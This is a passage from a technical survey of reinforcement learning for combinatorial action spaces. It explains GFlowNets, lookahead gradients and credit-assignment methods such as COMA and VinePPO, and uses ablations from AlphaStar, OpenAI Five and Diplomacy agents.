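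$$0.4 \times \tfrac14 = 0.1, \qquad 0.4 \times \tfrac34 = 0.3, \qquad 0.6.$$

A policy that maximizes reward always goes right and earns 6. The GFlowNet averages 4.6, but 20 samples from it include all three solutions about 88% of the time. This variety is useful when the reward is only a rough guide, as in the search for drug molecules, where a chemist wants several different candidates to test.

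To learn these probabilities, Nikolay Malkin and colleagues proposed in 2022 to minimize the *trajectory balance* loss,

$$\Big(\log \frac{Z\,\prod_t P_F(\text{step } t)}{R(x)\,\prod_t P_B(\text{step } t)}\Big)^2,$$

where $P_F$ is the policy, $Z$ is a learned number, and $P_B$ divides a solution's reward among the different ways of building it. Suppose that the solution worth 6 is a pair of items that the agent can pick in either order. If each order received the full 6, the pair would come up 12 times out of 16, not 6 out of 10. Setting $P_B$ to one half for each order corrects this.

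When each solution can be built in only one way, this is equivalent to using an entropy bonus with weight 1 and $\log R$ as the reward, because $e^{\log R} = R$. In 2023, Daniil Tiapkin and colleagues extended the equivalence to solutions that can be built in several orders.

GFlowNets therefore share the entropy bonus's problem with large action spaces. If one joint action has a reward of 1 and $10^{24}$ others have a reward of one millionth each, the good action gets a probability of about $10^{-18}$. Raising all rewards to the fifth power gives the good action nearly all the probability, but also makes it as isolated as under ordinary reward maximization.

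GFlowNets can also miss *modes*, which are separate groups of high-reward solutions. In the example above, suppose the policy goes right only once in a million tries. With $Z = 4$ and the correct shares on the left, the loss is almost zero on every sample the agent normally sees, although the policy almost never reaches the solution that accounts for 60% of the total reward. A sample on the right has a loss of about 200, but the agent has to draw it first. The loss has an advantage over ordinary policy gradients because it is valid for solutions from any source. The agent can train on stored or deliberately varied solutions without changing the target, whereas a priority queue trains the network to repeat whatever is in the queue.

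### Looking several steps ahead

A policy gradient judges an action by what the current policy would do afterwards. On the tightrope described by Koren and colleagues, stepping on looks terrible to an agent that would then choose wrongly. Tree search instead judges the step by the best choice available after it. Koren and colleagues build this into the update:

$$\pi(\cdot \mid s) \leftarrow \mathrm{proj}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid s) + \eta\, d(s)\,(T^m Q^\pi)(s,\cdot)\big].$$

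The operator $T$ replaces the policy's next choice with the best one, and $T^m$ does so for $m$ steps. "proj" turns the result back into valid probabilities. With $m = 0$, this is the ordinary policy gradient.

For an agent that never steps on the rope and would choose wrongly if it did, the ordinary value of stepping on is −10, but the value with one step of lookahead is +1. With lookahead, the agent starts stepping on before it has learned the second choice, so its reward falls at first. The reward then rises to the optimum sooner than with the ordinary gradient, even when training with the ordinary gradient starts some attempts on the rope. On the ladder of five states, an agent that starts in the first state and always goes left needs a lookahead depth of four to detect the reward.

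Koren and colleagues prove that increasing the depth never adds policies where the method can stop. A policy is a stopping point at depth $m$ if, in the states it visits, choosing the next $m+1$ actions freely and then following the policy can't do better than following the policy throughout. A plan with $m$ free choices is a special case of one with $m+1$, where the last choice matches the policy's, so every stopping point at depth $m$ is also one at depth $m-1$. The worst stopping point therefore never gets worse as depth increases, and with unlimited depth only optimal policies remain.

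The theorem does not guarantee that each extra step removes a local optimum. On the tightrope, a depth of one already removes all of them. The theorem also does not give a depth that is sufficient in general or show how fast the method converges, and Koren and colleagues leave both questions open. Their experiments use small tabular problems with known rules. They leave a version that learns from samples and works on large problems for future work.

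The computation needed for lookahead grows only linearly with depth if the agent has a table of all states. An agent in a combinatorial action space has no such table. If it chooses 17 orders one at a time, with 26 options each, it would need to examine about $10^{24}$ combinations to look ahead to the end of its turn.

*Direct Policy Gradients* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2019) searches only near what the policy already does. Each possible sequence of actions gets a score $G$, equal to its log-probability plus random noise, and the sequence with the highest $G$ is an ordinary sample from the policy. The program then searches for a sequence with a higher value of $G + \epsilon R$ than the sample, where $R$ is the reward. If it finds one, the update raises the probability of the new sequence and lowers that of the sample. Suppose the sample is BB, with $G = 2$ and a reward of 0.6,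 and AA has $G = 1.5$ and a reward of 1. With $\epsilon = 2$, the value is 3.5 for AA and 3.2 for BB, so the policy moves from BB towards AA. With $\epsilon = 1$, it is 2.5 for AA and 2.6 for BB, so nothing changes.

Repeating a mediocre action doesn't reinforce it, whereas the sampled updates that lock agents in do. A positive $\epsilon$ also makes the agent favour variation in reward that comes from its own choices, but not from luck in the environment. The search can stop at the first improvement, which is easy to find early in training but takes longer to find as the policy improves.

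This method also has to return to earlier states and try other actions from them. Doing so takes very little computation in routing problems, where the simulator only adds up distances, but a kitchen robot that drops a plate cannot return to the state before the drop. In games with huge action spaces, agents can limit the search to a short list of candidate joint actions, and double-oracle methods extend that list as the search goes on.

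## How can the reward be divided among the parts of an action?

An agent can judge one part of an action by comparing the reward with what it would have expected if that part had been different, or with what it expected before choosing that part. Both comparisons reduce noise and speed up learning when the agent's estimates are accurate. But the policy still moves in the same direction on average, so the agent can still end up in a local optimum.

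Suppose a joint action has ten parts, each chosen by an independent head. Each part adds 1 to the reward if chosen well and subtracts 1 if chosen badly, and each head chooses well half the time. The expected reward is 0, so the value baseline is 0, and the update for every part uses the same total reward. For any one part, that total is its own contribution of plus or minus 1 plus the sum of the other nine contributions. That sum is noise with a variance of 9, so its standard deviation is 3, three times the size of the part's own contribution.

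In about a quarter of samples, the combined contribution of the other nine parts outweighs a part's own, and the update moves that part the wrong way. In another quarter, the total is exactly 0 and nothing changes. The agent needs to average 81 samples to shrink the noise in the update to a third of the signal. With $n$ parts, the noise in a single-sample update has variance $n-1$, so with 1,000 parts the agent needs about 9,000 samples to reach the same ratio. If it observed each part's own contribution, one sample would be enough.

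### Holding the other parts fixed

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, gave each part its own baseline. Their method, COMA, trains a critic to estimate the return $Q(s,a)$ of a joint action. The credit for part $i$ is

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q\big(s, (a_{-i}, a_i')\big),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for all the other parts. The sum is the average return over the choices the agent could have made for part $i$, with everything else unchanged. In the ten-part example, the other nine contributions cancel and each part receives exactly its own plus or minus 1.

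In the first section's example of two French units, the reward is 1 if both hold, 3 if Paris moves with support from Marseilles, and 0 otherwise. Each unit picks either of its orders half the time, so the expected reward is 1. Suppose Paris moves and Marseilles holds, which earns 0. An ordinary value baseline gives both units a credit of −1. COMA puts more of the blame on Marseilles, which did not support the move. Paris gets −0.5, because moving earned 0 and holding would have earned 1, an average of 0.5. Marseilles gets −1.5, because holding earned 0 and supporting would have earned 3, an average of 1.5.

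The baseline for a part does not depend on that part's own choice, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason as a state baseline. An older technique, difference rewards, compares the result with what would have happened under a default action. It needs a simulator that can replay the situation, and someone has to choose the default. COMA instead uses a critic that takes the other units' orders as inputs and outputs one value for each possible order for the unit in question, so a Diplomacy unit would need 26 outputs rather than $10^{24}$.

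Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small StarCraft battles in which a separate policy controls each unit, using only information about the unit's surroundings. All units receive the same reward, based mainly on damage dealt and taken. The table shows the percentage of battles won at the end of training, averaged over 35 runs. "Separate critics" is the better of two versions in which each unit's critic uses only that unit's observations. "Value baseline" uses COMA's central critic but subtracts the ordinary value.

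| Battle | Scripted rule | Separate critics | Value baseline | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

COMA beat the value baseline in every battle, by 4 to 10 points, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap in all battles except the one with wraiths. In three of the four battles, most of the improvement over separate critics came from the central critic, not the counterfactual baseline. In the last battle, the scripted rule (run into range, then concentrate fire on one enemy at a time) won more often than any learned policy.

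Wu, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines*, applied the same idea to a single agent with independent heads. They also derived the baseline that minimizes variance, assuming that different weights control different parts of the action. In practice they use a baseline that takes less computation, learning a single estimate of $Q$ and, for each part, evaluating it with that part replaced by its average value. This worked about as well as averaging $Q$ over several sampled values of the part.

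They measured how the benefit grows with the number of parts on a one-step task, where the agent has to match a fixed list of $m$ numbers and is penalised by the squared error. With 12 numbers, the factorised baseline and a state baseline both took 45.6 rounds of training. With 100 numbers, the factorised baseline took 136 rounds and the state baseline 150. With 2,000, they took 595.5 and 671.5 rounds, a saving of 11%. This is far less than one would expect from the noise calculation. A likely reason is error in the learned baseline, which was a linear function of random features fitted to the agent's own samples.

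Both methods assume that the agent samples its parts independently. In an autoregressive policy, each part affects which later parts the agent samples, so the baseline for a part can depend on the earlier parts but not, without a correction, on the later ones. The natural baseline is the expected return given the earlier parts, and the credit for a part is the change in that expectation when the agent adds the part. In the ten-part example, this again gives each part its own plus or minus 1.

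### Where the reported gains came from

Several groups reported large gains from baselines that depend on the action. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, found that most of the gains they examined had other causes. They split the variance of the gradient into three sources: the states the agent visits, the action it samples in each, and what happens afterwards. Making the baseline depend on the action can reduce only the variance from sampling the action.

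On a simulated humanoid robot, later events contributed much more variance than the action did after an ordinary state baseline was subtracted, so even a perfect action-dependent baseline would have made little difference. With smoothed advantage estimates, which replace some of the randomness of later events with predictions, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but a learned one did no better than a learned state baseline.

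They then read the code behind three of the earlier papers:

- Q-Prop rescaled its main term but not the correction that keeps the gradient unbiased. With both rescaled, it performed about the same as TRPO, the predecessor of PPO on which it builds.
- A method based on Stein's identity had reported cutting variance by up to six orders of magnitude. The value network in that comparison was poorly trained, and adding a plain state baseline gave a similar reduction. The code also fitted the baseline to the same batch that it then used for the update, which biases the gradient.
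- The continuous-control code for a method called LAX had two serious errors. After Tucker and colleagues fixed them, it showed no gain over a state baseline.

The biased versions of Q-Prop and the Stein method sometimes performed better, so the implementation choices were useful, but the papers attributed the improvement to something else. A simple change that made the value network account for the time left in the episode improved results more consistently than any of the unbiased action-dependent baselines.

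Tucker and colleagues could not check Wu and colleagues' code because it was not available when Tucker and colleagues submitted their paper. They also tested almost entirely on continuous control, and they expect such baselines to help more where one action can decide the outcome. Writing a formula or planning a route is an extreme case. The score is fixed once the agent has finished, so all the variance for a given problem comes from the agent's own choices. The hard part is learning a critic that is accurate over an enormous number of joint actions, most of which the agent has never tried.

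### Comparing related joint actions

A critic can also score several versions of the sampled action. Yue, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Action On-Policy Learning with Action-Value Critic*, generate these versions by reusing the same random numbers. For each part, the agent draws one random number per option and picks the option for which

$$\text{random number} \times e^{-\text{score}}$$

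is smallest. Swapping the random numbers of two options, in every part at once, may lead to a different joint action. The critic scores all the joint actions that result, and the update depends on the differences between them.

Suppose a part has two options with equal scores, and the random numbers are 0.3 for A and 0.7 for B. The agent picks A because its number is smaller, but it would pick B if the numbers were swapped. If A's score is higher by 2, its number is multiplied by about 0.14, so the agent picks A both before and after the swap. A part that keeps its choice under every swap gets no update and adds no noise of its own. With $C$ options per part, the agent has fewer than $C(C-1)/2$ new joint actions to evaluate, however many parts there are.

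The CARSM method does not isolate one part as COMA does. If all ten parts of the example are undecided, the swap flips all ten, so each part's update still contains the contributions of the other nine. This noise falls as parts become nearly certain, because the swap then leaves most of them unchanged.

Yue and colleagues tested CARSM on simulated robots with each control divided into 11 settings, which gives up to $11^6$, or about 1.8 million, joint actions. Over five runs per task, it learned faster than two other variance-reduction methods on five of six tasks, all but HalfCheetah. As the gradient estimator inside TRPO, it improved results on three of the six tasks and made little difference on the others. An earlier version without a critic did better on two of three simple tasks with the same number of training episodes, but it had to play out every alternative, which took up to 1,024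 extra rollouts for each estimate.

### Marginal contributions to a set

An agent that builds a set one item at a time can credit each item with how much it adds to the items already chosen. *Building action sets in a deep reinforcement learner* uses this amount as the reward for each pick, and reports faster and more stable learning in two environments with combinatorial actions.

If each item is credited with the reward it adds when picked, the credit depends on the order in which the agent picks. Suppose item X is worth 5 alone, item Y is worth 4 alone, and the two are worth 6 together because they overlap. If the agent picks X first, X gets 5 and Y gets 1. If it picks Y first, Y gets 4 and X gets 2. Averaging over all orders gives the *Shapley value* from game theory, which is 3.5 for X and 2.5 for Y. With $n$ items, an exact calculation needs the worth of all $2^n$ subsets, so methods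 that use Shapley values estimate them from a sample.

Marginal credit also requires incomplete sets to have measurable value. If only the full combination of ten sub-actions earns a reward, the first nine picks add nothing and the tenth gets all the credit.

### Credit across time

The same problem arises over time in a game, where the reward for a win at the end has to be divided among hundreds of moves. RUDDER (Arjona-Medina et al., 2019) moves the reward to the step that caused it. According to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a sequence model learns to predict the final return from the part of the game played so far, and each step's reward is the change in that prediction.

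Suppose the prediction starts at 0.5, stays at 0.5 after the first move, rises to 0.8 after the second, falls to 0.2 after the third, and the game ends in a loss, worth 0, after the fourth. The four moves receive rewards of 0, +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. The agent learns at once that the third move was the worst. If it had only the final result, it would have lowered the probability of all four.

*Hindsight credit assignment*, by Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues in the same year, compares how often the agent takes an action overall with how often it took that action in games with a given result. If the agent chooses an order half the time, and the order also appears in half of its wins, the order made no difference. If it appears in 90% of the wins, then by Bayes' rule a win is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely after that order as on average.

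Similar methods exist for language-model agents that search the web or run code over many turns. Some use a language model to judge in hindsight which turns mattered, and others estimate what would have happened without a given turn. Zhang shows that a text log may not contain enough information for this. Suppose an agent answers questions using either a search engine or a database, and succeeds every time. It uses the database exactly when some condition holds, which is half the time, but the log doesn't record the condition. The log would be the same if the database always works and the search engine fails under the condition, or if the search engine always works and the database fails without the condition. Always using the database would succeed 50 percentage points more often than always using the search engine in the first case, and 50 points less often in the second. No method that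 reads only the log can therefore tell whether the database deserves positive or negative credit. Restoring the environment to its earlier state and trying the other tool would show which case is true.

### Restarting a written answer in the middle

A language model's answer is an autoregressive joint action of hundreds or thousands of tokens, and often the only reward is for whether the final result is correct. GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, gives every token in an answer the same credit. *EPIG-Tree (2026)* points out that this penalizes the correct steps in a failed attempt along with the mistake.

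PPO's value network is supposed to give finer credit. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, found that it does this badly and replaced it with estimates from sampled answers. An unfinished answer is only text, so the model can continue it more than once. VinePPO has the model finish the answer $K = 9$ times from the end of each reasoning step, and takes the share of correct results as the value at that point. The credit for a step is the value after it minus the value before it, and every token in the step receives that credit. The update uses the extra answers only to estimate values.

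In one of their examples, the model knows that $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$, and has to find $g(4)$. It should look for the $x$ at which $f(x) = 4$, but its second step proposes finding $f(x)$ when $x = 4$. That step gets a credit of −0.6, and the steps after it, which faithfully carry out the wrong plan, get 0. In general, most steps barely changed the chance of success.

The VinePPO experiments used two models, with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, on school-level and competition mathematics. Each method trained on 64 answers per training question. VinePPO used the settings tuned for PPO and changed only how credit was assigned, so the comparison isolates the effect of that change. It reached the highest test accuracy on both datasets with both models, and its lead was larger on the harder competition problems.

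Each VinePPO training step took longer, 380 seconds against PPO's 80 for the small model and 583 against 312 for the large one. It still matched PPO's best accuracy with 9 times fewer steps for the small model and 2.8 times fewer for the large one, which Kazemnejad and colleagues report as 3.0 and 1.51 times less time. (The figures for the small model don't quite fit together, since 9 times fewer steps at 4.75 times the length would save a factor of about 1.9.)

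The VinePPO paper investigated why PPO did worse than VinePPO by estimating the true value of many unfinished answers from 256 completions each. PPO's value network came within 0.05 of the true value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO. For most of training, the network was little better than chance at picking the best of five possible next steps. Its errors grew towards the end of an answer, where the text is less like what it was trained on. Yet the network looked good on the usual check, the share of variance it explains, which was 0.7 to 0.9.

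VinePPO's estimates are noisy. At a point where the model succeeds half the time, an estimate from nine attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so the difference between two such estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.24. As the number of attempts per estimate, $K$, increased from 1 to 3 to 9, accuracy rose and the total training time to reach a given accuracy fell. These answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, whereas Zhang cites an average of about 23,000 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 on a competition exam. Restarting from every step of an answer that long would take far more computation.

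### Branching and cheaper estimates

Tree sampling reduces the computation needed by letting answers share their beginnings. The model writes one opening and several continuations, which may branch again. *TreeRPO (2025)* scores each step by the results of the paths that continue from it, and compares that score with those of other steps that branch from the same point. It cuts steps at a fixed number of tokens, and lists both this and slow sampling as limitations.

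Methods differ mostly in where they branch. *Why Tree-Style Branching Matters for Thought Advantage Estimation in GRPO (2025)* describes TreeRL as branching at tokens where the model is uncertain, while the paper's own method branches at the marker that ends the model's reasoning. According to *SCAD (2026)*, Tree-GRPO branches at the points where an agent reasons or uses a tool. EPIG-Tree describes where to branch as an unresolved question.

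*Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs (2025)* needs no special sampler, because several answers to one question already form a tree wherever they begin with the same words. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, which gives a starting value of 0.5. Five answers share one opening, and four of them are correct, so that opening raises the value to 0.8 and earns +0.3. The other three share a different opening and all fail, so that opening lowers the value to 0 and earns −0.5. Once an answer has diverged from all the others, its estimated value is its own result and stops changing, so this method adds nothing to the credit of later steps.

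Other methods avoid extra sampling altogether. Zhang's survey, which covers 69 papers up to July 2026, describes several:

- SPRO measures how much the chance of a correct answer drops when one step is removed. It reports training 3.4 times as efficiently as GRPO.
- SCAR treats the segments of an answer as players in a game and estimates their Shapley values.
- CARL updates only the actions about which the model was uncertain. It matched full training with 72% fewer gradient updates.
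- PURE learns a score for each step and values an answer by its worst remaining step instead of the sum. With a sum, the model can hide a bad step by adding many safe ones.

Zhang warns against ranking these methods, since each result comes from its own models, tasks and budgets. CARL also relies on uncertainty, which differs from contribution. *TPPO (2026)* still uses a value network and tries to improve credit by training it better, with no extra rollouts or supervision. It also describes SPPO, which instead treats the whole answer as one action with a single value because credit for individual tokens was too unstable.

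### When correct credit points to the worse solution

Giving each part of an action the right credit can still leave the agent at a local optimum. In the two-part action where independent heads got stuck choosing two Bs, a counterfactual baseline gives each head the right credit in every sample. But when both heads choose A with probability 0.3, the average credit for choosing A over B is 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so both still move towards B. Noise in the credit might carry the agent to the better side by luck, and removing it makes that less likely. Foerster and colleagues prove only that COMA converges to a local optimum, since their baseline doesn't change the expected gradient. They also found that the main obstacle to controlling more units was the difficulty of exploring together, rather than the size of the central critic.

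Restarted rollouts have the same limit, because the current model writes the continuations. Suppose a model solves a problem 42% of the time after its usual opening and 30% of the time after a better opening that it has not yet learned to continue well. An accurate estimate therefore gives the better opening less credit. An autoregressive policy can still recover if it samples that opening often enough to learn the rest, as in the earlier calculation with exact gradients.

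More accurate credit does not help at first on the task that gives a reward only when all ten sub-actions are correct. Even after a correct first choice, a continuation succeeds once in a billion tries, so nine restarts would almost certainly all fail, and every sub-action would get zero credit whether it was right or wrong.

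## How did agents for games with enormous action spaces get past the problem?

Designers mainly helped the agents find good actions instead of leaving them to chance. AlphaStar learned good actions from human games of StarCraft II. OpenAI's agents for the team video game Dota 2 received hand-made rewards that guided them towards good actions step by step. Diplomacy agents searched for better orders close to the ones they already played. All of these systems combined several remedies and used a great deal of computation, so the best evidence about which part mattered comes from *ablations*, experiments that remove or add one component at a time.

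### Imitating human players

Vinyals and colleagues describe a typical trap in StarCraft. An agent that has learned to build and control ground units might do better with flying units, but it does worse in every game where it tries them because it does not know how to use them. To benefit, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of commands over thousands of steps.

AlphaStar therefore began by learning to predict human actions in 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning started from this policy and used two methods to keep human strategies in play. The agent received a penalty whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy. In some games it also earned extra reward for following a strategy taken from a randomly chosen human game. The strategy was described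 by the first 20 buildings and units and by everything the player went on to make. Because of this reward, an agent that won with ground units still had to practise with flying ones.

The ablation uses Elo ratings, in which a larger gap means the higher-rated player wins more often. A bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's easiest built-in bot 418, and its "elite" bot 603.

| Use of human games | Elo |
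|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| Also a penalty for leaving that policy | 1,400 |
| Also human strategies to follow | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent ended up weaker than the easiest bot. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to an agent that started from imitation, and the penalty that held the agent near human play added another 380. These runs used one map and one pairing of the game's three races and stopped after ten billion steps, so they do not show that an agent without human games would fail however long it trained. Each row builds on the one above, so adding the components in a different order might have divided the gains differently.

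No published ablation replaces AlphaStar's autoregressive policy with independent heads, so it is unknown how much that policy contributed to the agent's success. Vinyals and colleagues did test changes to how the network processes observations and selects units. Adding a pointer network, a component that selects items from a list of any length, raised the imitation policy's win rate against the elite bot from 7% to 36%. Two further changes to the network raised it to 87%.

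The large action space also made training updates harder. AlphaStar learned from games played by slightly older versions of its policy. The standard correction for this gives less weight to steps that the current policy is unlikely to repeat. With so many choices, two policies rarely pick exactly the same action even when they behave almost identically, so the correction discards useful data. Dropping it from the value estimates raised the win rate against a fixed set of opponents from 49% to 73%. Adding a form of self-imitation, which uses the recorded result for as long as the play was better than expected, raised it to 82%.

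Letting the value network see the opponent's hidden units during training had the largest effect in this group of tests, raising the agent's win rate from 22% to 82%. Better value estimates mattered about as much here as any change to exploration.

### Opponents that look for weaknesses

An agent that plays only against itself can cycle between strategies, learning to beat its latest version while forgetting how to beat older ones. In the ablations, pure self-play reached an Elo of 1,519, but its average win rate against its hardest past opponent was 46%. Mixing self-play with games against the past versions that were hardest to beat raised the Elo to 1,540 and that win rate to 71%.

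AlphaStar's full training used a *league* that also contained *exploiters*. Some trained only to beat the current main agents, and others looked for strategies that no agent in the league could beat. An exploiter can specialize because it needs only one strategy that works against its target, however odd. The main agents then have to learn to counter that strategy. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,824. The exploiters sometimes restarted from the imitation policy, so they also relied on human games.

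One AlphaStar ablation looks like a different kind of local optimum. The agent's actions per minute were limited to keep it comparable with people, and removing the limit lowered its Elo from 1,540 to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suspect that the agent then perfected its control of individual units instead of learning new strategies.

The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players.

### Hand-made rewards in Dota 2

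OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without imitating human players. In this game, two teams of five heroes try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each hero makes about 20,000 decisions per match. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) reports that the agent beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games.

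The designers first made the problem smaller. A hero's action combines a command, a delay, a target unit and a position, for up to $30 \times 4 \times 189 \times 81$, or about 1.8 million, combinations. Masks and unused parameters cut this to between 8,000 and 80,000 on average, depending on the hero. Five copies of one network each chose actions for one hero, though the team still had roughly $10^{19}$ to $10^{24}$ joint actions. Hand-written rules bought items, chose which abilities to improve and controlled the delivery courier. The agent played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

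Giving the agent more control later in training was risky because it sometimes quickly learned never to use a new action, and so never encountered the few situations where the action helps. The agent also learned to avoid Roshan, a powerful monster that kills weak teams, and kept avoiding it even after becoming strong enough to win. Berner and colleagues addressed this by randomizing Roshan's health during training, sometimes setting it close to zero, so that early attempts could succeed.

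Choosing among fewer options at a time can also help an agent that starts with only the rules. *Combinatorial Q-Learning for Dou Di Zhu* (You, Li and colleagues, 2020) studied a Chinese card game with more than 13,000 possible plays. DQN did not converge on it, and an actor-critic method levelled off early. An agent that first chose how to divide its hand into groups, and then which group to play, won about 30 percentage points more of its games against a hand-written program. Its network also compared the groups in a new way, so the two-stage choice may not explain the whole gain.

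Winning a Dota match earned each hero 5 points, but the agent also received smaller rewards along the way for gold, experience, health and destroyed towers, and lost a point when a hero died. Berner and colleagues tested a version that received only the final win or loss. It reached 155 on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written bot about 100 and the version that beat the champions 254, though it needed far more data than the agent with the full set of rewards. The intermediate rewards were therefore not essential for learning to play decently, but the test was small and leaves open whether an agent could reach champion level without them.

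Hand-made rewards can also create local optima. At one stage, OpenAI Five moved all five heroes as a group along one of the map's three lanes, which earned more reward in the short run but gave up the resources in the other two. The team responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random and penalizing them for leaving. In a later ablation, this made little difference.

The five heroes also had to share the credit. If hero $i$ earns $\rho_i$ and the team's average is $\bar\rho$, the hero receives

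$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho,$$

where $\tau$ is called *team spirit*. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the others nothing. With $\tau = 0.3$, that hero receives 0.76 and each teammate 0.06. With $\tau = 1$, all five receive 0.2, including four who may have done nothing useful. Full sharing matches the real goal, but it fills each hero's update with noise from the others. In the ablation, $\tau = 0$ learned fastest at the very start, and values of 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it. OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training.

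The entropy bonus helped too, but less dramatically. A weight of 0.01 worked best, and the agent still learned without any bonus.

The other main factor was scale. Each update used between one and three million time steps, and training ran for 180 days spread over ten months. In smaller experiments, agents trained with batches eight times larger reached a given skill level about 2.5 times sooner, so extra computation had diminishing returns. Learning also depended on fresh data, and using each sample two or three times instead of once could halve its speed.

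After the match against the champions, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with the final settings. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computation used for the original, and the new agent won more than 98% of its games against OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five, whose network and game had changed more than twenty times during training, therefore met the definition of premature convergence even though it had beaten the world champions. Nobody could see the shortfall until a better agent existed.

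### Proposing orders the policy never samples

Diplomacy agents also started from human games. In 2019 Philip Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet to imitate the players in about 150,000 of them, but further training with an actor-critic method did not make it significantly stronger. Anthony and colleagues also found no significant gain from this further training when they used an improved network.

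In the seven-player game Diplomacy, *sampled best response* replaces the policy-gradient update with a small search. The agent draws a set of candidate joint actions from a policy, samples what the other six players might do, and uses a value network to score the resulting positions. It plays the best candidate, and the policy network then learns to imitate that choice. A single agent trained this way scored between 19% and 26% against six copies of the earlier agent DipNet, depending on the variant, where seven equal players would average 14.3%. A single DipNet scored at most 2.3% against six of the new agents.

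The search can only choose among the candidates it draws. Anthony and colleagues drew half of them from the human-imitation policy, which supplies sensible orders from the start. An agent trained without human games has no such source, so if its policy gives a strong joint action too little probability, the search never considers that action and its probability never rises.

Bakhtin and colleagues built their agent, DORA, to break this loop. It keeps 50 likely joint actions per player and computes an approximate *equilibrium* among them, meaning a mix of actions for each player that no player could improve on by changing alone. The *double-oracle* step, adapted from an older method for solving large games, then looks beyond the 50:

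1. It generates a pool of 1,000 new joint actions for one player.
2. It scores each of them against the opponents' equilibrium play, using the value network.
3. If the best one beats the player's current expected score by more than 0.04, it joins the candidates.
4. The agent recomputes the equilibrium and repeats the process for the other players, for at most six rounds.

The policy network learns to predict the final equilibrium, so a useful discovery becomes an action that the agent proposes by itself.

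The method depends heavily on how the agent fills the pool, and random legal orders work badly. In the position where only two Austrian joint actions dislodge a French unit, Austria had just six units but more than four million joint actions. Even if the agent sampled only from the 400,000 or so that are properly coordinated, a random pool of 1,000 would contain one of those two about once in 200 attempts. An earlier version of the agent, playing France, never considered them, so it overrated its position and blocked its own unit's retreat, and human opponents quickly noticed.

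DORA instead takes a joint action already in the equilibrium, picks a random place on the map, and gives new orders only to the player's units next to that place. In an army of 17 units, a random joint action that improves two orders on one front must also get the other 15 right, while a local change keeps those 15 unchanged. If just two units stand near the chosen place, with 26 orders each, a random change produces a particular pair of orders about once in 676 tries. DORA can also replace a move and its support together, when changing only one would leave them mismatched.

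Bakhtin and colleagues measured the effect in the two-player version of the game, France against Austria:

| Double-oracle step in training | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 927 |
| Random proposals | 956 |
| Local changes | 1,023 |

Each figure has a standard error of 13, so the gain from random proposals is barely distinguishable from noise. The step also helped agents that used it only while playing. In one such test, where 0.5 is an even score, an agent scored 0.59 with local changes and 0.48 with random proposals against the same agent without the step.

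Replacing the network design used in earlier Diplomacy agents with a larger transformer and separating the policy and value networks raised the Elo from 898 to 1,123. This was more than twice the gain from searching for new orders through local changes.

The final two-player agent, DORA, learned without human games or intermediate rewards. Against five leading human players, including the top-ranked one, it averaged 87% over 26 games, or 78% after an adjustment for luck. An opponent trained specifically to beat it still won 90.5% of the time, and 85.8% when DORA also ran the double-oracle step during play.

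### Agents that learned different conventions

Training from scratch gave a much stranger result in the full seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues compared DORA with SearchBot, an earlier agent that combines imitation of human games with search, and with a third agent that learned first from human games and then through self-play. The table shows one agent's average score against six copies of another. A score of 14.3% means the two are evenly matched.

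| Single agent | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-start agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-start agent | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

DORA did slightly worse than average among SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot among DORAs was nearly helpless. Bakhtin and colleagues attribute this to the game's many incompatible equilibria. Two players who attack a third must agree on whose unit moves and whose supports it, and either arrangement works as long as both follow it. An agent with the opposite habit fails, however well it plays among agents like itself. The two independent heads had the same coordination problem, but here the parts of the joint action belong to different players, so no single player can fix the mismatch.

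Two DORA runs differed only in their random seed, yet a single agent from one scored just 3.2% against six copies of the other, and 7.5% with the roles reversed. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives a player the same expected score, which is why training from scratch could work so well for France against Austria.

Finding better orders still helped in the full game. An agent trained from scratch without the double-oracle step scored 3.5% against six SearchBots, and 20% more training with the step raised this to 8.0%. But the human-start agent did best when its candidates kept coming from the original human policy and training stopped early. Its score against SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. After 100,000 updates, it scored 34.3% with candidates from the human policy and 20.5% with candidates from the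 policy being trained. More self-play made these agents less suited to human-like partners and opponents.

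## Does reinforcement learning get stuck when the action is a language model's answer?

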